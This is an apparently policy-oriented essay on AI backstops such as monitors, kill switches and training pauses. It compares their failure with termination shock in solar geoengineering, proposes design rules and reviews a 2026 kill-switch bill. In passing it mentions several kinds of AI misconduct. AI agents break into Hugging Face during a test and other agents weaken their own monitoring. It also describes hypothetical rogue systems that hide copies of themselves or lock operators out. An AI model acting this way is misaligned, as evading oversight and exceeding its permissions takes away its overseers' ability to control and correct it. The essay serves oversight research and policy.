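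We can't know what OpenAI would have done if a monitor had caught the agents a day before they reached Hugging Face, but the response to the July 5 outage suggests it would have made another patch. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so its past conduct may be a poor guide. The next serious failure it contains will be a better test, if outsiders hear about it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, warned on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this might be the last major warning shot.

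### A checklist for contained failures

METR wants investigators to determine what led a model to misbehave, how training produced that behavior, and whether the planned remedy would reliably address the cause. The checklist below builds on those questions and applies them to OpenAI's two responses.

| Question | After the July 5 outage | After the July 21 disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Do the people who can stop the work know what the model did, as well as what it broke? | No | Yes |
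| Can investigators trace the behavior to its training or its task? | No | Largely |
| How long did the affected work stop? | About two days | Largest planned run still on hold in late August |
| Did the company look for the same behavior elsewhere? | No sign of it | Yes, in millions of past runs |
| Did outsiders check the diagnosis? | No sign of it | In part, over six days at OpenAI |
| Did outsiders check the remedy? | No sign of it | Not in that investigation, which excluded it |
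| Did the company change how it trains models? | No sign of it | Under way in August |
| Does the retrained model misbehave less on new tests with the monitor off? | No retrained model to test | No figure in the August account |
| Did similar behavior return? | Yes, on July 8 | Two agents weakened their monitoring in October |

The October cases in the last row show that some agents were still going beyond their instructions. The cause may have been different, so these cases don't show that the August repairs failed.

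A company that can't yet report on a retrained model after one month may need longer, since METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If the company releases a more capable model and still can't answer, it is relying on the backstop instead of making a repair. When a failure has no outside victim, these questions may go unasked unless the company has agreed in advance to answer them.

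## Working out what happens when a backstop stops

A developer that relies on a backstop instead of fixing the cause of a harm has to keep the backstop working for as long as the cause remains. If the backstop stops, the harm it was holding back can return much faster than it built up. This is called termination shock. Climate researchers have studied it for solar geoengineering in far more detail than anyone seems to have studied an equivalent for AI.

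### Why hidden warming returns quickly

Reflective particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so aircraft would have to keep spraying for a very long time.

If spraying stopped, the first few months would be fairly mild. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, estimate that 92 percent of the particles would remain after one month and half after eight. The oceans also warm slowly. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) cites a study in which a one-year interruption reduces a large program's cooling by about 20 percent, and the lost cooling returns soon after spraying resumes.

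A permanent stop is much worse. At least half of the hidden warming would return within ten years and nearly all of it within one or two decades, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025). McCusker, Armour and colleagues simulated a world with very high emissions in which spraying begins in 2035 and stops abruptly in 2060 (*Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, 2014). Over the next 20 years the planet warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the rate observed since 1975. Jones, Haywood and colleagues found that 11 climate models all showed rapid warming after a stop but differed on how it would affect plant growth (*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, 2013).

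The planet ends up about as hot as it would have been if nobody had ever sprayed, so the extra damage comes from how fast it warms. Farmers have less time to change crops, and animals have less time to move. If spraying had led governments to cut emissions less, the planet would also end up hotter. McCusker and colleagues found that the rate of warming depends mainly on the level of greenhouse gases, so crowding out would make a termination shock larger and faster.

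### Whether governments could prevent a shock

Parker and Irvine think that people have exaggerated the danger. A shock requires the cooling to be large, to stop suddenly and to stay off for many months, and governments could prevent any of these:

- They could keep the program small. If 0.2°C of extra warming per decade is tolerable, a program could hide about 0.4°C and stop overnight, because only about half of the hidden warming returns in the first decade.
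- They could phase the program out. At 0.2°C per decade, that takes 50 years for each degree of cooling.
- They could restart it during the buffer, the months between the last flight and a noticeable rise in temperature.

A restart would need spare aircraft and somebody willing to fly them. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large program costs $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. On those figures, the United States or China could restart it alone for less than 1 percent of its economic output, even after a disaster destroyed 70 percent of that output. If several countries could spray, a country that wanted to end the program would also have to stop all the others. This protects the climate from a sudden halt, but Parker and Irvine acknowledge that it could leave people harmed by the spraying with no way to end it.

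In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) think this relies too much on governments behaving sensibly. Their main concern is *latent risk*, a danger that lies dormant until some other disaster sets it off. A severe solar storm, for example, could cut electricity and ground aircraft for months, disabling both the main fleet and the spare one while governments were busy restoring power. After a nuclear war, smoke would first cool the planet further. The planet would then overheat, because the particles would be gone and there might be nobody able to replace them.

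They also doubt that governments would restart a program just because it was affordable. They cite an estimate that three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have brought $17.4 trillion in benefits and cost at most $120 billion, but production stayed low. The comparison is a little unfair to Parker and Irvine, because much of the benefit from extra vaccine would have gone to other countries, whereas a country that restarted the spraying would protect itself, and one such country would be enough. The solar storm is a better objection because it would leave countries unable, as well as unwilling, to restart the spraying.

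Both papers accept that a small program carries little of this risk and that a large enough global disaster could end a big one, but they disagree about how likely that is. Tang and Kemp cite a model in which the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9 percent a year. Phasing out one degree of cooling safely takes 50 years, and over that time the chance adds up to 36 percent. This is only one model, and such a war might not end every program, but a gradual phase-out leaves decades in which a disaster could end the program.

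Removing the cause can take even longer. In the economic model from *The Geoengineering Put*, spraying has a 0.5 percent chance each year of stopping forever. This risk gives researchers a reason to work on carbon removal, the only way to reduce the masked warming. But removal research recovers only when carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, and by then the particles are masking about 1.1°C of warming.

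Even after a breakthrough, removal in the model can lower the concentration by at most 1.92 parts per million a year. At that rate, going from 706 back to 512, the level at which spraying became necessary, would take 101 years with no new emissions. The chance of a termination during those years is about 40 percent. The model leaves out natural absorption by forests and oceans, so the real concentration would probably fall faster. In the baseline case, people in the model are still better off with geoengineering because it spares them decades of damage before the hidden warming becomes large.

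### A monitor that fails after hiding misalignment

The closest AI equivalent of termination shock is the failure of a monitor that had been stopping most of the harm from misaligned systems while the underlying problem grew.

Suppose misaligned systems would do 1 unit of harm in year zero, and this doubles every year because companies use more of them and give them more important work. A monitor blocks 90 percent of the harm, so people see 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.8 units, which looks like a small problem. If the monitor fails in year three, harm jumps from 0.8 to 8 at once. Without the monitor, people would have seen harm of 1, 2 and 4 by then, and might have done something about it.

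How much this matters depends on how people respond to the warning. Suppose they begin a repair in the first year that visible harm reaches 1, and the repair takes three years and completely removes the problem.

| Case | Repair begins | Total harm before it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Year 0 | 7 |
| Monitor keeps working | Year 4 | 12.7 |
| Monitor fails at the start of year 3 | Year 3 | 56.7 |
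| Same failure, but the developer counts the failures it stops and acts on them | Year 0 | 0.7 |

In the second case, the monitor never fails but still makes things worse, because it delays the repair by four years. In the last case, the developer reacts to the harm that would have happened without the monitor, so the repair is finished by the time the monitor fails. The example repeats the problem of lost warnings and adds a sudden failure.

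The table assumes that people respond to visible harm and that their repairs work. If nobody repaired anything, the monitor would have reduced total harm through year three from 15 to 8.7, despite failing.

A partial failure could be harder to recognize. If the catch rate slips from 90 to 80 percent, visible harm doubles, and a developer might wrongly conclude that its models, rather than its monitor, had become worse. A developer may also miss a complete failure, as Anthropic did for eleven months with one of its misuse classifiers. A grounded fleet of spraying aircraft would be much easier to notice.

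The comparison with climate breaks down in several other ways:

- There may be no buffer. The atmosphere takes months to respond, but an agent that no longer has a monitor can do damage within minutes.
- The system may have caused the failure itself. Restarting the flights would restore the cooling, but restarting a monitor that a model has learned to evade may achieve nothing. A spare monitor that uses the same underlying model might have the same weakness, much as a solar storm could disable both fleets of aircraft.
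- The developer can switch the system off. Nobody can quickly take a century of carbon dioxide out of the air, but a company can stop running a model this afternoon. It could then restore the monitor or retrain the model before turning it back on.

A large advantage of AI is that people can switch the system off, which could turn most termination shocks into ordinary outages. But this advantage lasts only as long as people can manage without the system.

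### Switching off AI that people depend on

Suppose a hospital uses AI agents to schedule operations and order drugs. They work well, so the hospital stops training people to do these jobs. A few years later, a government orders the agents shut down because they may be dangerous. The backstop works as intended, but using it does damage because the hospital has stopped training people who could take over.

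This is only loosely like termination shock, because the shutdown takes away a useful service and no suppressed harm returns. A power cut is a better comparison. SRM360 points out that people feel a power cut almost immediately, while an interruption to spraying would do little for months. People would probably feel the loss of critical AI services quickly too.

The more people depend on an AI system, the more harm it does to shut it off, so they become less willing to do it. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a shutdown would certainly prevent it. If the shutdown would do 10 units of harm, officials should order it when they think the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent. If dependence has raised that harm to 200 units, they should wait until the chance is above 20 percent. The off switch works as well as before, but sensible officials will no longer use it when the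 chance is between 1 and 20 percent.

The catch rate of an off switch therefore has to include the chance that somebody will use it. If a switch works 95 percent of the time but officials use it in only half of the emergencies that call for it, its catch rate is 47.5 percent. A developer that plans its alignment work around 95 percent is making the same mistake as the overconfident developer in the earlier worked example.

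Real officials may wait even longer than this calculation suggests. People who would lose income, a convenience or an AI companion have a reason to oppose the shutdown, and uncertainty about the danger makes it easier to argue for delay. Those who support the shutdown may still disagree about who has the authority to order it.

Good engineering also makes an AI system harder to shut down. Engineers try to remove single points of failure so that a service survives the loss of a power supply or a data center. Anyone who wants to shut that service down then has to find and stop all of its parts. Software is also easy to copy, so other people may start it again. Parker and Irvine recommend spare capacity and many independent operators to keep solar geoengineering going, but these same features are a problem when someone needs to stop an AI system.

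There is little experience to draw on. A US government directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, and access began to return after 19 days. Customers could presumably use other models in the meantime, so the episode is a poor guide to what would happen if a government switched off most AI services at once.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The mildest are confined to a single data center. More serious ones shut down groups of data centers or parts of the internet. The most extreme cut off electricity and industrial production, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. As a rule of thumb, a response is justified only if the damage from the incident is at least comparable to the damage from the response.

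He recommends preparing society to live through a shutdown, for example with more secure supplies of food, medicine and power, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. He also argues that this could deter an AI system that was considering whether to resist human control, because the threat of a shutdown would be more believable. The deterrence argument is speculative and applies only to systems that plan in this way, but the case for backup supplies doesn't depend on it. Preparation could also lead to some risk compensation if companies used more dangerous systems because society could survive switching them off.

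Recovery carries a risk much closer to termination shock. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions before removing the threat "essentially resets the clock". A rogue system might, for example, hide copies of itself on people's phones and computers, then restart when it saw news that the restrictions were ending. The shutdown would then be suppressing the harm, and a country that can't bear the cost may have to end it too early. Spraying the stratosphere, at $12.5 billion a year, would be easy to sustain by comparison.

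He notes that replacing the affected networks and computers would make people almost completely confident that the threat was gone, but he thinks they are unlikely to do this unless the damage has been close to existential.

### The end of a pause

A government might also respond to a serious failure by pausing the training of more powerful models. If chip factories keep working, computing power builds up during the pause, and developers could use it all as soon as the pause ends.

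Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year. After a three-year pause, a developer can train a model with eight times as much computing power as before. It makes that jump in one step, without learning from the models it could have trained at two and four times the original amount if there had been no pause.

That jump resembles the sudden return of hidden warming, but a pause differs from solar geoengineering because it stops the dangerous activity, and alignment researchers can keep working during it. Suppose they can initially align models up to size 1, and three years of work raises this to 4. If the government then lifts every restriction at once, developers can still build models twice as large as researchers know how to align. If it instead sets a limit of 4 and raises it as the research improves, developers stay within the safe range. This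 is equivalent to a gradual phase-out, and it could take much less than 50 years.

The size of the jump is very uncertain. Chipmakers might build less if they expected a long pause, and companies might use the new chips to run existing models. But companies could switch those chips to training later, so they still count toward the jump. Training methods could also improve if the pause allowed small experiments, and those improvements would be harder to count than chips.

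A pause does the least good when it reduces the alignment work it was meant to make time for. If lawmakers treat the pause as the solution and funding for alignment falls, the safe size might still be 1 when developers are ready to train at size 8.

### Assessing a particular backstop

An assessor can find out how badly the end of a backstop would hurt by answering five questions:

1. What is it suppressing? For a monitor, this is the number of serious failures that would happen without it. For a pause, it is the gap between the largest model that developers could train and the largest that the rules allow. For a shutdown, the assessor should also list the services that would stop.
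2. How fast is that growing? A backstop that is safe to lose today may not be safe to lose in two years.
3. How long is the buffer between losing the backstop and suffering serious harm?
4. Who can restore it, and how quickly? A spare doesn't help if the same event disables it, or if nobody has the authority to turn it on.
5. Can primary effort catch up before the buffer runs out?

Suppose a company's monitor stops 45 serious failures a month and tests suggest that its catch rate is 90 percent. If that is right, the agents attempt about 50 a month and 5 get through. If the true catch rate is only 50 percent, they attempt 90 and 45 get through. Suppose also that attempts double every six months, that replacing a broken monitor takes two weeks, and that the company's staff can do the agents' work for three days.

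If the monitor breaks, the company can safely switch the agents off for those three days, but it then has to run them without a monitor for the other 11. About 18 serious failures would get through in that time, compared with about 2 if the monitor had been working. If the monitor breaks a year later, about 73 would get through. If the staff could cover for the full two weeks, none would get through in either case.

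Retraining the agents to stop attempting these things takes nine months, during which the number of attempts would nearly triple. The company can't do that in three days or two weeks, so it has to start while the monitor is still working, when visible harm gives it the least reason to.

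## Designing a backstop that keeps alignment work going

A developer needs a reason other than visible harm to keep working on alignment. Seven design rules could help. They are inferences from the economic models, the climate experiments and the accident histories, and nobody has tested them on AI developers. A company could adopt most of them on its own, and a regulator could require them all.

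### Claim only the catch rate that tests support

In the first set of worked examples, overestimating the catch rate raised expected harm fivefold. This mistake is easy to make with small tests. A monitor that catches nine of ten staged failures seems to have a catch rate of 90 percent, but a monitor with a true rate of 61 percent would do at least that well about one time in twenty. A careful estimate would use the lowest rate that the tests can't rule out at 95 percent confidence, which here is about 61 percent.

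| Staged failures caught | Apparent catch rate | Rate the tests support |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% |
| 29 of 29 | 100% | 90% |
| 299 of 299 | 100% | 99% |

In the first worked example, a developer that plans on 90 percent cuts its alignment effort by half, while one that plans on 61 percent cuts it by about a fifth. A developer can plan with its best estimate, but a regulator should hold it to the lower figure, because the developer knows more about the monitor than anyone else and benefits from a high number.

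The main difficulty is staging hundreds of failures that are realistic enough to fool a model that recognizes tests. A good monitor will also get too little credit until the tests are finished. A developer can game the rule by staging easy failures, tuning the monitor to the test set or leaving out bad results, so outsiders should write the tests and publish every attempt. Even then, the rate applies only to the kinds of failure the outsiders thought of.

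### Require an alignment case that gives the backstop no credit

An *alignment case* is a written argument, with evidence, that a model will behave well even if nobody is there to stop it. Keeping it separate from the case for the monitor guards against what happened at Boeing, where trust in the pilots led to lower requirements for the software. The best evidence would again come from unfamiliar tests, run with the monitor switched off in an environment where the model can do no damage.

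This rule can waste money if the monitor really catches 90 percent of failures, as in the first worked example. If it catches only half, forcing effort back up from 2.30 to 4.61 reduces expected harm by 4.5, about twice what it costs. The extra work reduces expected harm by more than it costs whenever the true catch rate is below about 74 percent, so the rule is most useful when the regulator doubts the developer's figure for that rate.

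It might also be too strict for now. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and Anthropic publishes more than most. If regulators demanded proof that nobody can supply, they would effectively ban new models or, more likely, come to accept weak cases, which developers would get good at writing. In a more workable version, the developer would list the failures that its evidence can't rule out, then restrict what the model may do accordingly.

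### Diagnose each serious activation before wider release

When a monitor catches a serious failure, the developer should find the cause and test a repair before giving the model more users, more permissions or more important work. This counters the loss of warnings that Kulveit described. The rule must also cover use inside the company. OpenAI restarted its testing two days after the outage of July 5, 2026, and a rule limited to public products would not have applied to that restart.

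Investigating failures before a release delays it. If a monitor stopped 45 serious failures a month and each needed its own investigation, the release would be held up indefinitely, so developers should group failures that seem to share a cause. They also need a quick way to dismiss false alarms. When nobody can find the cause of a failure, the developer should remove the permissions that made it dangerous.

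The rule penalizes a developer for catching failures. The developer can avoid a delay by classifying an activation as minor or by making the monitor less sensitive. Auditors could counter this by planting staged failures among the model's real tasks. A less sensitive monitor would miss more of them, and the developer would have to claim a lower catch rate.

### Leave the developer bearing part of the loss

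Insurers have three standard tools against moral hazard. A *deductible* makes the policyholder pay the first part of any loss. An *exclusion* removes coverage for certain losses, such as a fire in a warehouse whose owner turned off the sprinklers. *Inspection* lets the insurer check the sprinklers, then raise the premium or refuse to insure the building if they don't work.

A deductible can restore much, but not all, of the effort that full insurance discourages. In the formula from the first worked example, a failure costs 100 and its chance is e^(−a), where *a* is effort. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, the policyholder has no financial reason to make any effort. With a deductible of 20, the best effort is ln(20), or 3.00, and the chance of a loss is 5 percent, compared with 1 percent without insurance.

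These tools fail when the possible loss is much larger than the developer's worth. Suppose an AI failure would do harm of 10,000 and the developer is worth 100. Bankruptcy limits its loss to 100, so it makes the same effort as if the harm were 100. The chance of failure is then 1 percent and expected harm is 100. If the developer could pay for all the harm, it would raise its effort to 9.21, and expected harm would be 1. No deductible can produce that effort, because the developer can't pay more than 100.

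An insurer that excludes AI catastrophes leaves the victims unpaid and has no reason to inspect for catastrophic risks. An insurer that covers catastrophes up to a limit of 50 has reason to inspect only as carefully as a loss of 50 justifies. Insurers also have almost no record of such losses to set premiums from, and a flaw in one popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day. Inspection is still useful because it happens before the loss, but a regulator will probably have to do it for catastrophic risks.

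A regulator could also charge developers for serious failures that their backstops catch. If the developer in this example has a monitor that catches 90 percent of serious failures, its effort drops to 2.30 and expected harm is still 100. If it must also pay 50, an amount it can afford, for each caught failure, its optimal effort rises to 4.01 and expected harm falls to about 18.

The charge for a caught failure has to be less than an uncaught failure would cost the developer, or the developer would do better to turn the monitor off. The charge also gives developers a reason to hide failures, so those that report their own should pay much less than those whose failures an auditor discovers. The charge would be too strict for a developer that could pay for the whole loss, because that developer already has enough reason to be careful.

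### Commit alignment resources in advance

A manager may sincerely intend to return to alignment after the next release, then put it off again until the one after that. Wagner and Merk compared the climate problem to a lack of self-control, and a standard remedy for that is to commit in advance. If a company commits to a level of alignment work before the monitor arrives, it can't quietly lower that level later. In the earlier example, the company's computing power doubled while its alignment research grew from 10 units to 12. A commitment of 10 percent of computing power would have required 20.

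Reserving a fixed share of resources for alignment research can be wasteful if the company runs out of good research ideas or if AI agents make the research much cheaper. It may also do too little. In Gan's model, requiring labs to use a quarter of their computing power for safety still left the chance of catastrophe above 50%.

The obvious way around this rule is for a company to relabel product work as alignment. The label could be partly true, since training a model to follow instructions helps both alignment and sales. An outside body should define what counts as alignment work, and monitoring should have its own budget. The company could still change the amount, but it would have to publish its reasons first.

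### Rehearse the shutdown and the recovery

Refineries and chemical plants already use automatic emergency shutdown systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why an AI version is more complicated. Someone could intervene in the software, the network or the hardware, and disconnect one chip or a whole data center. The organization that controls the right switch may not be the one that developed the AI system.

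Before ordering a shutdown, officials would need to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive intervention that would stop it, who controls that intervention, and how to check that it worked. A drill lets them answer these questions before an emergency. It also shows whether customers can cope without the system and whether anyone is willing to use the switch, which affects the switch's true catch rate.

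Shutdown drills interrupt real services, and a badly run drill could hurt people. A hospital might begin with one department and keep the AI system ready to restart. Developers can make a drill too easy by holding it on a quiet Sunday, warning everyone beforehand and choosing a model that few people use, so some drills should come without notice. A successful drill could also lead to risk compensation if the company decides it can safely give its agents more dangerous work.

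### Make reliance on the backstop expire

A developer should have to justify its reliance on a backstop again by a set date or when its models reach a set level of capability, whichever comes first. If it can't, the backstop stays on, but the developer loses permission to use it as a basis for expanding the model's use. Letting the backstop expire would cause the kind of sudden stop that leads to termination shock.

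This rule counters hidden harm that grows slowly. If attempts at serious misbehavior double every six months, there will be four times as many at each annual review as at the one before. Setting a capability level as well as a date would trigger a review if capability jumped between scheduled reviews. The scheduled reviews would catch changes unrelated to capability, such as customers forgetting how to work without the system.

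The drawback is repeated testing, and customers may hesitate to build on a product whose permissions could shrink. A developer can stay just below the capability level or pass it in many small upgrades, and reviewers may start renewing permissions out of habit. It would help if permission lapsed automatically unless a regulator renewed it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, 2026. The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It places duties on a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

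Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. Companies would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Four kinds of event count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
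- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission.

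None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, DHS can determine that an incident has occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, which DHS must verify. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request is denied if DHS doesn't reply within five days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

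Fines can reach $2 million a day for violations such as lacking a working switch, and $20 million a day for defying an order. The smaller fine is more than the average daily revenue of the smallest company covered, about $1.4 million. But a company that earns $20 billion a year from its AI takes in about $55 million a day, so defying an order and paying the fine might be cheaper than complying. The Attorney General could still take the company to court.

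### How the bill compares with the rules

The bill doesn't offer developers liability protection or an easier path to release in exchange for a switch, so it avoids the strict moral hazard in the earlier example of a law that excused owners of an approved switch. Two of the four triggers also apply to resistance or concealment that hasn't hurt anyone yet, so the government could learn of some failures before they became disasters. But the bill does little to keep alignment work going.

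| Rule | What the bill contains | Amendment that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only a tested catch rate | No test of the switch before an emergency | Yearly tests by outsiders, with every result sent to DHS |
| Separate alignment case | Nothing | An alignment case before release, including results with the monitor off |
| Diagnose serious activations | A report within 15 days, with no duty to find the cause | A diagnosis and a tested repair before wider release |
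| Developer bears part of the loss | Fines for breaking the rules, none for the failure itself | A charge for serious failures, and a clause stating that compliance is no defense against damage claims |
| Commit alignment resources | Nothing | A published commitment and yearly accounts |
| Rehearse shutdown and recovery | DHS must consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure | Yearly drills that include cloud companies and major customers |
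| Make reliance expire | DHS updates its rules every year | Automatic loss of permission to expand use unless the developer supplies new evidence |

One provision could even discourage testing. A technical defect in the switch doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch is unlikely to discover a defect, so the switch could be broken for a year without penalty. Starting the 30 days from the date of a required test would fix this.

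The exclusion of testing is more serious. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face and to the government's order against Anthropic's models. But the break-in began during an internal test, and Anthropic understood the order to be about a jailbreak. Unless a jailbreak led to deaths or large damage, it would count as a covered incident only on a stretched reading of the definition. The draft is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, which may be why it fits that incident so badly. DHS could not correct this itself, because the bill lets it redefine the companies and systems covered but not what counts as an incident. Congress should amend the exclusion so that it ends as soon as a system affects anything outside its test environment.

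The bill might also miss new models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas OpenAI had not released a model involved in the break-in. And if the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in March would have earned nothing the year before, so its developer would have no duties for it until the following January at the earliest. DHS could close this second gap in its yearly update.

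Some of the bill's supporters expect risk compensation and welcome it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in the sponsors' announcement that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers that can monitor and shut down their agents to release products faster and enter higher-stakes markets. That may be good for business, but in Trammell's model it makes a safety gain disappear. If Beall is right, an alignment case before release would matter more.

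### Whether the bill will pass

In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects could improve then, because Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that Democrats control. However, President Trump threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

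Kennedy's kill switch bill competes with other AI bills. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu's bill would be a natural place for an alignment case, but if it moves separately from the kill switch bill, Congress could pass the kill switch without the testing requirements.

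### California and Britain

According to a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain the ability to shut a model down. A draft of its successor, SB 53, required them only to disclose whether they had that ability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom's September 2026 order revived parts of the vetoed bill.

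State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) placed no duty on developers. It told state agencies to report by November 16 on several possible changes to the law, including:

- a kill switch that an independent organization would verify on an ongoing basis
- independent auditors working inside the laboratories
- outside verification of developers' risk assessments
- a duty to report loss-of-control incidents.

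Ongoing verification comes closer to the rule on tested catch rates than anything in the federal bill does. The auditors could also review an alignment case if the law required one.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that went further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Combining a backstop with prevention would make it harder for a developer to treat the shutdown power as sufficient. But independent testing could just as easily assess monitoring systems as alignment, and the published summary includes no minimum for alignment work.

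None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state doesn't have to publish its criteria for the independent verifiers until May 2027. Congress could also block state action. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections.

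The UK government has rejected a kill switch. That avoids any loss of alignment work that a legal requirement might cause, but it doesn't by itself improve alignment. Developers can still rely too heavily on their own monitors, and the government would have less power to act if those monitors failed.

### Legal objections

In *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen describe a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a kill switch would not solve this problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They want regulators to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

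Their scenario is a strong objection to a switch that depends on servers the AI has seized, but a weaker objection to the other interventions Feldgoise and colleagues describe, such as blocking network connections or cutting the power. The danger to infrastructure is real, and an attacker might also take control of the switch. The bill tells DHS to consider disruption and backup systems, and it leaves the switch with the company rather than the government. These provisions reduce the danger but don't remove it, and regular drills would reduce it further.

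Bambauer and Nguyen's strongest argument is that lawmakers should concentrate on testing, since Congress has limited time. But a switch and a testing law are compatible, and testing won't find every failure.

Klaassen and Frazier asked who would pull a kill switch, what it would shut off and when. Under the bill, DHS gives the order, only after a covered incident, and the company carries it out on the system at issue. The definition of a covered incident is still vague, though, because pursuing an unintended goal could describe anything from an escape attempt to an agent booking the wrong flight. The response must be proportionate, but the company has to obey while it appeals.

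Vagueness also weakens the incentive to do alignment work. A developer that could be shut down over a trivial error gains less from preventing serious ones. A list of examples, with a maximum response for each, would help both the developer and the official. Even a vague process might be better than none. In June, the government disabled Anthropic's models through an export law not designed for the purpose, and Lieu's office called this awkward.

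### Whether conditions would delay protection

A supporter of the bill could fairly object that these amendments would make it longer, more expensive and harder to pass, while no federal law guarantees that anyone can shut down a dangerous system. The delay could do a lot of harm. Suppose a shutdown switch would prevent 1 unit of expected harm a month, and negotiating the amendments takes six months. If the amendments then prevented another 0.25 units a month by keeping alignment work going, they would take two years to make up for the delay.

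Most of the rules, however, don't delay the backstop. A company can install a switch today and test it next month. The alignment case, the diagnosis of failures and the expiry date restrict how far a developer may expand its use of a model, so they can slow a release without slowing the backstop. Only a rule that kept the switch out of service until it had passed every test would leave people unprotected, so nobody should adopt one.

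The political delay is harder to avoid. Congress could require developers to have a switch and, in the same law, set conditions that take effect one year later. DHS would have time to prepare, and developers would know what was coming. Leaving the conditions for a separate law would be riskier, because the public and lawmakers may lose interest once the switch exists. If sponsors can't get votes for both, the present bill still seems better than nothing, since it doesn't reward developers for having a switch.

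That judgment would change if the bill offered developers something in return, such as immunity from lawsuits or automatic approval for new models. Developers could then cut their alignment work as soon as the bill passed, relying on a switch that nobody had tested. In that case, Congress should settle the conditions first, even if that delays the switch.
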